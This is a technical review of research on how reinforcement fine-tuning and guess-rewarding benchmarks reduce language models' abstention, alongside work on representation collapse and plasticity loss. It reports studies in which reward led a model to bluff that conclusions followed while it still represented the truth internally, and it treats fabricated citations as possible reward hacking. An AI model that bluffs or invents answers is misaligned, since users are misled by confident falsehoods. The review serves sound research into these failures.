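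Standard training sharply reduced abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% after. In the table, the number before each arrow comes from standard training, and the number after it comes from a separate run in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training data. In that run, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on an unanswerable problem and still earned 0 on an answerable one.

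| Model | Abstention, rewritten problems | Abstention, word problems | Abstention, factual questions | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

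Standard training reduced abstention to near zero, but the rates were already low. Before training, the models answered most unanswerable questions, with average abstention rates between 0 and 0.2 across the three tests. The strict scoring may also exaggerate the drop. A model that has learned to always put a number in the box gets no credit even if it explains in its reasoning that a fact is missing. *AbstentionBench*, which found a much smaller drop in Tülu 3, used a looser definition of abstention.

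Accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems that each model attempted eight times, fell by 3 to 10 points after the 10% replacement. With so few problems, a change of this size in one model could be chance, but all four models got worse. On the other four mathematics tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 2. Some of the loss may come from mistakes in the training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged only 87% of them correct.

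Replacing 1% of the data had little effect, but replacing 30% or 50% raised Qwen2.5-7B's average abstention rate to about 0.95. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45, and Llama's fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 at every ratio.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but its average abstention rate reached about 0.9 at 30%, so it could evidently learn to abstain. A plausible reason it improved so little at 10% is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already tries. At that ratio, each batch has about 100 unanswerable problems, so a model that abstains on 1% of them gets only about one rewarded abstention per batch to learn from.

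### What the recovery says about features

The return of abstention is consistent with the features having been there all along. The instruction-tuned models often reached high abstention rates within 50 steps, after roughly 5,000 outputs on unanswerable problems at the 10% ratio. Such a fast return would be more surprising if the models had to build the features from nothing than if they only had to learn to use existing ones.

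The three larger models also learned to tell answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems apart. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of the unanswerable word problems and still solved 88% of the answerable grade-school problems in GSM8K, so it wasn't abstaining indiscriminately. People wrote both sets, so the model wasn't just spotting traces of o3-mini's rewriting. The factual questions are weaker evidence because Shi and colleagues tested no answerable ones. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than a mathematics problem would also score 0.99 on them.

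But this experiment compared two runs from the same starting model, so it did not show a model regaining abstention after losing it. In the 10% run, the unanswerable problems were there from the first step and could have protected a feature that standard training would otherwise have eroded. The results are therefore consistent with the erosion argument. A better test would take the checkpoint that had stopped abstaining, train it on unanswerable problems, and see whether it learned to abstain faster than the original model. Shi and colleagues did not do this, nor did they use probes or steering to examine the internal features of either model.

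Bottman and Oblomkov examined a model's activations after rewards had changed its behavior, though on a logic puzzle. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model received facts and rules and had to say whether a given conclusion followed. The reward deliberately gave credit for saying that it followed, even without a valid proof. In runs where this bluff scored higher than an honest attempt, the model could end up claiming that almost every conclusion followed. On the simpler version of the puzzle, a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still recover from the activations whether the conclusion actually followed. So a reward can make a model stop reporting a distinction that it still represents. This experiment does not establish whether the same is true of abstention after mathematics training.

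### Benchmarks that reward guessing

The benchmarks that developers use to compare models create the same incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), which first made this argument, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention might score 3 or 4 and a fair answer containing hallucinations might score 5 or 6. The paper argues that benchmark scores favor guessing even when no one uses them as a reward, because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and models.

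Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, so its accuracy was lower even though it made far fewer errors. With an added instruction that only correct answers counted and errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

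Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in every question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea with a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from using it. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty level. (When errors carried no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.) But stating the penalty did not make the models well calibrated. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

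*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better scoring may reduce some hallucinations but cannot remove their source, because a language model has no way to detect when its answer lacks a basis. On this view, abstention is just a text pattern that the model learns to reproduce. But GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that it can detect unfounded answers fairly well. It was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Making it answer almost all the others added only 5.8 percentage points to its accuracy, which implies that it got roughly 9% of those right.

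A more serious objection, raised by Naboulsi (2026) in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, is that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes of hallucination without separating them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them by asking open models for citations that were well known, obscure or nonexistent. Post-trained models invented many more citations than pretrained ones. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to invent was strongest, but it was not. He concludes that only changing the reward during training could prove that the reward was the cause. Wei and colleagues' comparison of rewards provides this test for abstention in two fairly small models. No one has published a similar experiment showing how much benchmark rankings, as opposed to training rewards, make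 models guess.

Penalizing errors can also backfire when developers use the score as a training reward. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under certain conditions, a model trained this way drifts toward abstaining on everything. They also observed that within ten steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

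Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that reliable abstention requires benchmark reform, a stronger claim than Kalai and colleagues make. He wants benchmarks to score abstentions separately from errors, report how often models abstain, include questions where abstaining is correct, and measure calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). He rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models, subtracting one point for each error. GPT-4o, which ranked second on accuracy, fell to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. A model that never answered would have beaten all eight, so he recommends publishing calibration together with scores at a range of penalties.

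The best objection to Ravikumar's claim, which he raises himself, is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already improved abstention through additional training, without benchmark reform. He replies that this training helps mainly when a model detects its own uncertainty, and conjectures that it fails when the model is confident but wrong. His evidence includes the 24% drop in *AbstentionBench*, but that figure comes from models that learned to reason by imitation. The low guessing rates of some 2026 models are also evidence against his view. Benchmark reform would probably help, but he hasn't shown that it is necessary.

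Yin and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics made a model more likely to call tools it did not have, and that its internal representations of tool reliability had collapsed. They attribute the failure to this collapse. Ravikumar also uses incentives to explain this failure, arguing that the training taught the model to always produce a number and that this habit carried over to requests it should have declined. He reads the changes in the late layers as a sign of the new habit.

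## Representation collapse and loss of plasticity in deep reinforcement learning

The idea that reinforcement learning can wear away a network's internal features comes from research on agents that play video games or control simulated robots. Long training can leave these agents with fewer distinct features, less ability to learn and, in the worst cases, no skill at games they once played well. The agents' networks are thousands of times smaller than a typical language model.

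### How many directions a network uses

To measure how rich a network's features are, researchers usually look at the last hidden layer, which feeds the output. They run $N$ inputs through the network and put the layer's $D$ activations for each input into one row of a matrix $\Phi$. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_D$, measure how strongly the activations use each of $D$ perpendicular directions. A direction's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. (The term is slightly loose, because the formulas do not subtract the average activation first.)

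Moalla and colleagues mainly use the 99%-variance rank, the smallest number of directions that together hold more than 99% of the variance:

$$\min\left\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2}>0.99\right\}$$

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same formula without the squares, which gives small directions more weight. They call the result srank. The effective rank has no cutoff:

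$$\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\right),\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

It equals the number of directions when the activations use them all equally, and it approaches 1 when one direction dominates. (Some papers, confusingly, also call srank the effective rank.)

*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) defines feature rank as the number of singular values $\sigma_i$ for which $\sigma_i/\sqrt{N}$ exceeds a fixed threshold. This count falls if all the activations shrink toward zero, whereas the other measures depend only on the activations' relative sizes.

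Suppose a network's features vary along four directions. If each direction has a quarter of the variance, all these measures equal 4. If one direction has 99.4% of the variance and the others have 0.2% each, the measures give different values. The table shows these values before and after one of the low-variance directions disappears.

| Measure | Shares of 0.994, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.002 | After losing one small direction |
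|---|---|---|
| 99%-variance rank | 1 | 1 |
| Effective rank, computed from variance shares | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Effective rank, computed from singular values | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| srank | 4 | 3 |
| Feature rank (threshold 0.01, total variance 1) | 4 | 3 |

An important feature can account for very little of the variance if it is rarely active. Suppose the feature for "this request fits more than one target" is as strong as the dominant feature when active, but only one request in 500 activates it. It would account for about 0.2% of the variance, so training could erase it without changing the 99%-variance rank.

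Some of the other measures detect the loss here, but only because the network is small. In a language model with thousands of directions, losing one would change these measures too little to notice. It would be more informative to measure the feature itself, or at least to compute the rank on ambiguous requests, where the feature makes up a larger share of the representation.

The choice of rank measure also matters in practice. Moalla and colleagues tracked five during training and found average correlations between them of 0.51 to 0.99.

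### Dormant neurons and capacity loss

Many of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The input to this function is the neuron's pre-activation. If the pre-activation is negative for every input in a batch, the neuron is dead. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser test that compares a neuron's average activity with that of its layer:

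$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. If four neurons have average outputs of 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02, the layer average is 1, and the last neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.025.

This test can also miss rare features. A neuron that outputs 5 on one request in 500 and 0 on the rest has an average output of 0.01. In the same layer, it would count as dormant even if it were the only neuron that responded to ambiguous requests.

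Capacity loss is a direct measure of plasticity. Researchers take a checkpoint, train a copy of it on a new task for a fixed number of steps, and see how much error remains. Lyle and colleagues write this as

$$C_t=\mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(g_{\theta'}(x)-f(x))^2\right],\qquad \theta'=\mathcal{O}(\theta_t,f),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the checkpoint's weights, $\mathcal{O}$ is the extra training, and $g_{\theta'}$ is the network that results. The target $f$ is usually the output of another, randomly initialized network. If later checkpoints finish with more error, the network has lost capacity.

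The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity loss as the error that remains after such training minus the error of a network that learned the same task from random weights. This baseline would be too easy for a language model, because a fine-tuned model would learn almost any language task better than a random network, even if it had lost much of its plasticity. The checkpoint from just before the reinforcement stage would be a fairer comparison.

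### From value networks to ant robots

Kumar and colleagues found the problem in value networks, which predict how much future reward each action will bring. These networks usually learn by bootstrapping, where the training target is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of the reward still to come. On Atari games, the network's last layer had 512 activations but often ended up using only 20 to 100 directions. Scores generally fell as this number, the rank, fell. The rank collapsed even when the researchers restarted the network from random weights at every round of training, but not when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards the agent had actually received.

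Lyle and colleagues then showed that networks could lose the ability to fit new targets. They trained networks on 30 successive sets of arbitrary labels for the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks got worse at learning each new set, while networks with around a million parameters got better. In Atari games with frequent rewards, capacity fell but rank showed no consistent decline. Rank collapsed mainly in games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. One agent recovered from the collapse and went on to learn a version of *Pong*.

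A failing agent also collects poor data, which could explain why it stops improving. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a simulated four-legged robot 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, and it failed to recover even after almost a million new ones. They then trained a fresh network on data that another failing agent had collected. The fresh network quickly learned to run, so the data were good enough and the fault was in the old network.

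Sokar and colleagues found that the number of dormant (inactive) neurons rose throughout training on Atari games, and that most neurons that went dormant stayed dormant. Removing them did not affect the agent's performance, but a network with many dormant neurons learned a new target less well than a newly initialized network did. Dormancy can therefore reduce a network's ability to learn without affecting its current behavior.

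*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) showed that the problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. The networks learned thousands of image-classification tasks in sequence, each with a new pair of categories. Accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did no better than a linear model. In another experiment, a simulated ant trained to walk with PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the task never changed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

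### Why changing data and targets do damage

In most supervised learning, the training examples and their labels stay fixed. A reinforcement learning agent changes its own training data, because a better policy reaches new situations. If the agent has a bootstrapped value network, that network's training targets change as well.

A sudden change in targets can kill neurons, because the updates that correct the old outputs may push a neuron's pre-activation in the same direction for every input. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is negative for every input outputs zero and receives no gradient, so further training cannot revive it directly. If the pre-activation is instead positive for every input, the neuron becomes a linear function, and the network can represent fewer distinctions. The weights also tend to grow as the network fits one target after another. Klein and colleagues describe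 evidence that larger weights make the loss change more sharply, which makes training less stable.

Researchers disagree about whether changing inputs or changing targets does more harm. Sokar and colleagues blame the targets, because they found that dormant neurons became more common when they repeatedly shuffled the labels of a fixed set of photographs and less common when they left the labels alone. Klein and colleagues cite an opposing argument that new labels should require changes only to the output layer, while new inputs can require new features.

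Agents can become worse at learning from new data even when the kind of data stays the same. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) used PPO to train agents on successive sets of 100 mazes, all generated in the same way. Agents that kept their old weights did worse on later sets than agents that started afresh each time. Large weights and dead neurons accompanied the decline, but Juliani and Ash do not claim that either caused it.

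Reinforcement fine-tuning has only some of these sources of change. The correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same during training. GRPO also has no value network, so the bootstrapping that Kumar and colleagues identified cannot damage a model trained with it. But the model still learns from its own outputs, which change as it trains. Any collapse would have to come from training the policy, so research on PPO's policy network is the closer precedent.

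### Collapse in PPO

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They used two kinds of neuron for each robot, which made eight MuJoCo tasks. Each agent had separate policy and value networks, and they ran every configuration five times.

The policy network's rank declined in five of the six Atari games and seven of the eight MuJoCo tasks, and its pre-activations grew in all of them. The policy network also became worse at fitting new targets, especially sharply around the time its rank collapsed. In most environments, the value network's rank fell substantially only after the agent's performance had declined, so the value network was usually not the cause.

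PPO collects a batch of experience and then trains on it in several passes, called epochs. Each additional epoch adds updates on data from an increasingly outdated policy. Moalla and colleagues compared four, six and eight epochs on Atari, and ten, fifteen and twenty on MuJoCo. With more epochs, the pre-activations grew faster and the rank fell sooner. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the six Atari games and on three of the four MuJoCo robots. Even with the standard four epochs, agents collapsed on two of the Atari games when they trained for long enough.

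In the collapsed Atari agents, every neuron in the last hidden layer was dead. Their output then depended only on constants in the output layer, so the agents chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation.

A language model that had collapsed in this way would produce near-random text and could not solve mathematics problems, so a model that gets better at mathematics and stops saying "I don't know" has not collapsed. For the erosion argument to hold, the loss must be partial, removing the features behind caution while sparing the ones that earn reward. Moalla and colleagues saw rank decline well before performance failed, but they draw the causal link mainly around the point of collapse, when the rank on Atari was below ten.

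### How clipping fails

PPO's clipping should keep each policy update small. It works on one sampled action at a time, however, and ignores the effect of an update on other situations. Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only one live neuron left and must choose between two actions in two states, $x$ and $y$. The probability of the first action in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a_1\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d\,\phi(s)}},$$

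where $\phi(s)$ is the neuron's activation and $d$ is the difference between the output weights of the two actions.

Suppose $\phi(x)=1$, $\phi(y)=3$ and $d=0$, so the first action starts with a probability of 0.5 in both states. The action has a positive advantage in both, and clipping stops a state from contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 10%, to 0.55. Every update increases $d$, which raises both probabilities. State $y$ reaches 0.55 first and stops contributing, but updates from state $x$ continue to increase $d$. By the time the probability in $x$ reaches 0.55, the probability in $y$ is about 0.65, 29% above its starting value. If $\phi(y)$ were negative, each state's updates would instead lower the action's probability in the other.

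Clipping each state's update separately works better when the network has rich features, because updates on different states then interfere less. As the rank of the features falls, the output layer receives more similar inputs for different states, and interference increases. The policy then changes too much, which can damage the features further. Moalla and colleagues found that probability ratios fell far below the clipping limit around the time of collapse, but they found no significant relationship between the ratios and the state of the features where the features were still rich.

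Bottman and Oblomkov describe a spillover between questions that is the same kind of interference, and it could affect caution before any collapse. Clipping would not prevent it, because unanswerable questions are not in the batch.

### Proximal Feature Optimization as a causal test

A falling rank could be a side effect of whatever ruins the policy. To test whether the features themselves matter, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty that keeps them from moving too far in one round of training. They call it Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO):

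$$L^{\mathrm{PFO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\sum_t\left\|\phi_\theta(S_t)-\phi_{\mathrm{old}}(S_t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

In this formula, $\phi$ denotes the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, and "old" refers to the policy that collected the batch. The researchers penalize changes in pre-activations rather than activations because no gradient flows back through a dead neuron's output. They chose a power of ten for the penalty's weight that made the penalty about as large as the main PPO objective, and did not tune it further.

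The tests of PFO covered the tasks with the worst collapses, with fifteen runs per game across the three epoch settings. On the Atari games *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame*, the penalty kept pre-activations smaller, left fewer neurons dead, raised the rank and preserved more capacity. The policy also stayed closer to its clipping limits, and performance no longer collapsed on either game.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the features and the collapse went away, but it does not isolate rank as the cause. Holding the pre-activations in place also limits how much the action probabilities can change, so smaller policy updates may explain part of the benefit.

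Another of their interventions suggests that a high rank is not essential. When the policy and value networks shared all layers except the last, the highest ranks on *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame* fell, yet the agents collapsed less often. On *Gravitar*, where rewards are rare, sharing layers made the rank collapse completely and ruined performance. To check that rare rewards were responsible, the researchers hid 90% of the rewards in *Phoenix*, and sharing layers became harmful there too.

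It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. The Atari networks had three convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and the MuJoCo networks had two layers of 64. None was a Transformer, and none used weight decay or normalization layers, which rescale activations and are standard in language models. The evidence on whether normalization prevents plasticity loss is mixed. Juliani and Ash found that it did so on the mazes used for training but had inconsistent effects on new mazes, while Dohare and colleagues found that it made plasticity loss worse in their experiments.

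Lyle and colleagues conclude that large networks with rich learning signals resist capacity loss better than small ones with sparse signals. A language model in reinforcement fine-tuning is very large, which may protect it, but it often gets only one reward for thousands of tokens, which may make capacity loss more likely.

### What recent work has changed

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the standard explanation for the ant's collapse. The ant's policy computes an average movement and adds random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. As training proceeds, $\sigma$ tends to shrink and the agent explores less. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the shrinking $\sigma$ makes the gradient grow at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is small, even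 a slight change in the average movement has a large effect on the probability of a given action, so training becomes unstable.

Grieco and colleagues repeated Dohare and colleagues' experiment in which the friction under the ant's feet keeps changing. In the original study, a penalty on large weights prevented the collapse. Grieco and colleagues found that the penalty also kept $\sigma$ from shrinking as much. When they ran ordinary PPO but made $\sigma$ change over time as it had with the penalty, it did about as well as PPO with the penalty. They conclude that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain the success of the remedies they tested. That may be too strong for a single benchmark, but the experiment shows that an agent can appear to have damaged features when much of the problem lies in how it chooses its actions. The rival explanation for lost caution similarly attributes the loss to how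 the agent chooses actions rather than to damaged features. However, the result does not carry over directly to language models, which choose among tokens and have no $\sigma$.

Other studies from 2026 make the usual symptoms look less reliable. In *PRIME* (2026), which trains teams of drones to provide emergency communications, a standard multi-agent version of PPO kept a rank of about 9 or 10, compared with about 7 for a method that periodically resets neurons. PPO's higher rank did not come with a better policy, and 40 to 45% of its neurons were dormant. The paper suggests that noise from these neurons inflated the rank.

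Dormancy is also an imperfect measure of lost plasticity. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports that the dormant share of PPO's neurons rose in every setting with ReLU neurons, but that two environments had almost no dormant neurons. The study also measured how independently a network can change its outputs on different inputs. Agents whose dormant neurons were reset kept the number of such neurons near zero, yet they lost some of this independence in three environments, including two where ordinary PPO did not. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that repairs for multi-agent systems worked better when they targeted neurons by a criterion other than dormancy.

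Researchers still do not agree on what causes plasticity loss. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) cites evidence that no single proposed mechanism explains the loss by itself, and notes that a network may also recover. According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), most remedies modify the network without explaining why plasticity declines. Klein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that general regularization methods often work better than remedies designed for plasticity loss. Low rank or many dormant neurons in a language model would therefore justify further investigation but would not show why the model had become less cautious.

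### Collapse, lost plasticity and forgetting

Forgetting means that a network can no longer do something it used to do. Collapse, loss of plasticity and forgetting can each happen without the others. A network with many dormant neurons may still play its current game well, as in Sokar and colleagues' experiments. Another network may learn a second game quickly but overwrite everything it had learned about the first.

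Losing caution appears to be forgetting rather than a loss of plasticity. The Llama model that stopped abstaining in Wei and colleagues' experiment also became more accurate, so it could evidently still learn.

Studies of plasticity mostly set forgetting aside. Dohare and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two, and in one experiment they kept training on old image categories so that forgetting would not affect the results. Klein and colleagues' definition counts only performance on the latest task, so an agent could forget every earlier task and still show no loss of plasticity. Most of the research behind the erosion argument therefore measures a different kind of loss from the one the argument is meant to explain.

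High plasticity could make the erosion of caution worse. If the reward favors guessing, a network that adapts quickly will learn to guess sooner and keep less of its old caution than one that can barely learn. Methods that restore plasticity, such as resetting neurons, therefore would not necessarily protect caution.

Collapse could still cause forgetting if it removed a distinction that cautious behavior depends on. Suppose that clear and ambiguous requests to delete a backup came to produce the same activations in the file-server agent. The agent could then no longer act on clear requests while asking a question about ambiguous ones, whatever the reward. This could happen even if the network's overall rank had hardly changed.

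Loss of plasticity would matter more later, if developers tried to teach the agent to ask questions again. An agent that had become worse at learning might need many more examples to relearn the habit, or might never fully relearn it, even if the reward alone had made it stop asking.

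## Whether language models show the same collapse during post-training

Language models can lose plasticity, and reinforcement fine-tuning can reduce the number of directions their activations use. But the most severe collapse researchers have measured during GRPO came from learning rates high enough to also damage the model's performance. The studies that tracked the number of directions during reinforcement learning did not test whether the model also became less cautious.

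### What differs from game-playing agents

The agents that collapsed in Moalla and colleagues' experiments started from random weights and had to learn all their features during training. A language model already has features from pretraining, and reinforcement fine-tuning may mostly reuse them. Its normalization layers also limit the scale of its activations. Reinforcement runs are short, often a few hundred to a few thousand updates, with low learning rates and sometimes a penalty for departing from the reference model.

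The main similarity is that both kinds of model generate their own training data, which changes as they train. PPO and GRPO also use the same clipping rule, which limits policy changes only on outputs in the current batch.

Pretrained features don't necessarily make a model less vulnerable to erosion. A language model has many features that don't help it earn a mathematics reward, and fine-tuning could erode some that an Atari agent doesn't have at all, such as a feature for ambiguous requests.

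### Plasticity loss in language modeling

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tests whether transformers lose plasticity on ordinary text. The researchers trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding token embeddings), on 5 billion tokens from each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its prediction error fell, and discarded the copy.

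At first, practice on other languages helped the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, even though all of them had normalization layers and weight decay. The researchers defined the onset of plasticity loss as the point where this reversal began, and fitted it to model size:

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token language blocks before the onset. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating the formula gives an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and after about 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point to earlier work in which 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent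 decline at 2 trillion. Both results fit the formula, but a 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times the size of the largest model they trained.

The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning runs are much shorter. Shi and colleagues' models generated about 205,000 outputs during training. Even at 2,000 tokens each, that would be 0.4 billion tokens, less than a tenth of one language block. Even if the formula applied to reinforcement learning, the length of such a run would not plausibly cause plasticity loss. The length of pretraining might, since a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on more than 9 trillion tokens would already have passed the predicted onset. The decline after onset is gradual, though, and a model just past it may still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after the first cycle.

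Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a mix of all eight languages throughout, which casts doubt on the idea that changing data causes the loss. The usual internal signs did not reliably track the loss. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons in one layer became dormant, but in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle while the ability to learn Vietnamese kept getting worse.

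### Collapse across successive fine-tuning stages

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, looked for collapse after pretraining. They fine-tuned small open models in several rounds, mostly by training small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) and leaving the original weights fixed. After each round, they measured the effective rank of the activations on the same set of texts. They also trained a copy of the model on a new task for a fixed amount of training and recorded its score.

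The table shows one sequence for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with effective rank given as a share of its maximum. The last row adds a short round of general instruction data, which the researchers call a feature refresh.

| Checkpoint | Score on current target | Effective rank | Score on new task after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
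| After mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| After code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| After safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |
| After feature refresh | not given | 0.64 | 65.2 |

Every stage in this sequence is supervised, and the study's other sequences add only preference tuning, so none of the results come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The tables give no confidence intervals, and the text describes the target score as rising monotonically although it dips after the code stage. Rank and later learning both fell as total training increased, so the table does not establish that one caused the other.

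Safety training lowered the rank by 0.05, as much as mathematics training did. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is a form of caution, so the rank can fall while a model becomes more cautious.

Liu and colleagues tried four remedies. The first mixed 5%, 10% or 20% of general or earlier data into each stage. The second was the feature refresh. The third penalized hidden states for pointing in similar directions. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state from each one, computed the cosine between every pair, and added a multiple of the mean squared cosine to the loss. This penalty is zero when all the resulting vectors are perpendicular. The fourth penalized a stage's adapters for changing the model along the same directions as earlier stages.

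Liu and colleagues report that the remedies trade some performance on the target task for healthier representations, but they show most of these results only in plots. They do give a figure for the refresh, which recovered about 40% of both the lost rank and the lost ability to learn the new task. But the extra general data may have helped the model with the new task directly, regardless of its effect on rank.

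### Hidden-state rank during reinforcement learning

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran one of two studies that measured rank during reinforcement learning itself. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, they followed the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 through its training stages. The effective rank of its last layer rose during instruction tuning and preference tuning, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They show the size of the fall only in a plot. The rise during instruction tuning is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found, perhaps because the two groups used different models, texts and token positions.

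Abstention moved in the same direction as rank in two of these three stages. In *AbstentionBench*, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 abstained more after preference tuning and slightly less after reinforcement learning. But it abstained slightly less after instruction tuning, even though rank rose. Three stages are too few to establish a link, and *AbstentionBench* tested a model from a different reinforcement learning run than Tülu 3.1's.

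A falling rank does not necessarily indicate damage either. Li and colleagues found that rank also falls during a later phase of pretraining, while models get much better at answering factual questions.

In another experiment, they removed the ten strongest directions from the activations of OLMo-2-7B, a pretrained model, and its accuracy on a science test fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%. The model evidently relied on many weaker directions. Losing any one of them would barely change its effective rank, so the loss would be hard to detect by measuring rank.

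*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the analogy on an agent. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that clicks, types and selects items on simple web pages. Before GRPO, the model had learned the tasks by imitation and completed 49.1% of the test episodes.

The outcome depended on the learning rate. At $3\times10^{-6}$, the success rate was 52.7%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. At $1\times10^{-5}$, the success rate fell to 33.3%, and the effective rank of a late layer fell from about nine to nearly one. At $2\times10^{-5}$, the agent failed every episode even though its rank stayed at least as high as before training.

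To locate the damage, Gan and colleagues then restored some of the original weights in the agent trained at the middle rate. On a subset of moderately difficult tasks, the damaged agent succeeded 11% of the time. Restoring the attention weights raised this to 37%, and restoring the MLP weights instead raised it to 40%, compared with 37.1% before GRPO. Restoring a random set of weights of the same size raised it to only 19% on average. These results locate the damage but do not show that the fall in rank caused the failure, because restoring weights changes much more than rank.

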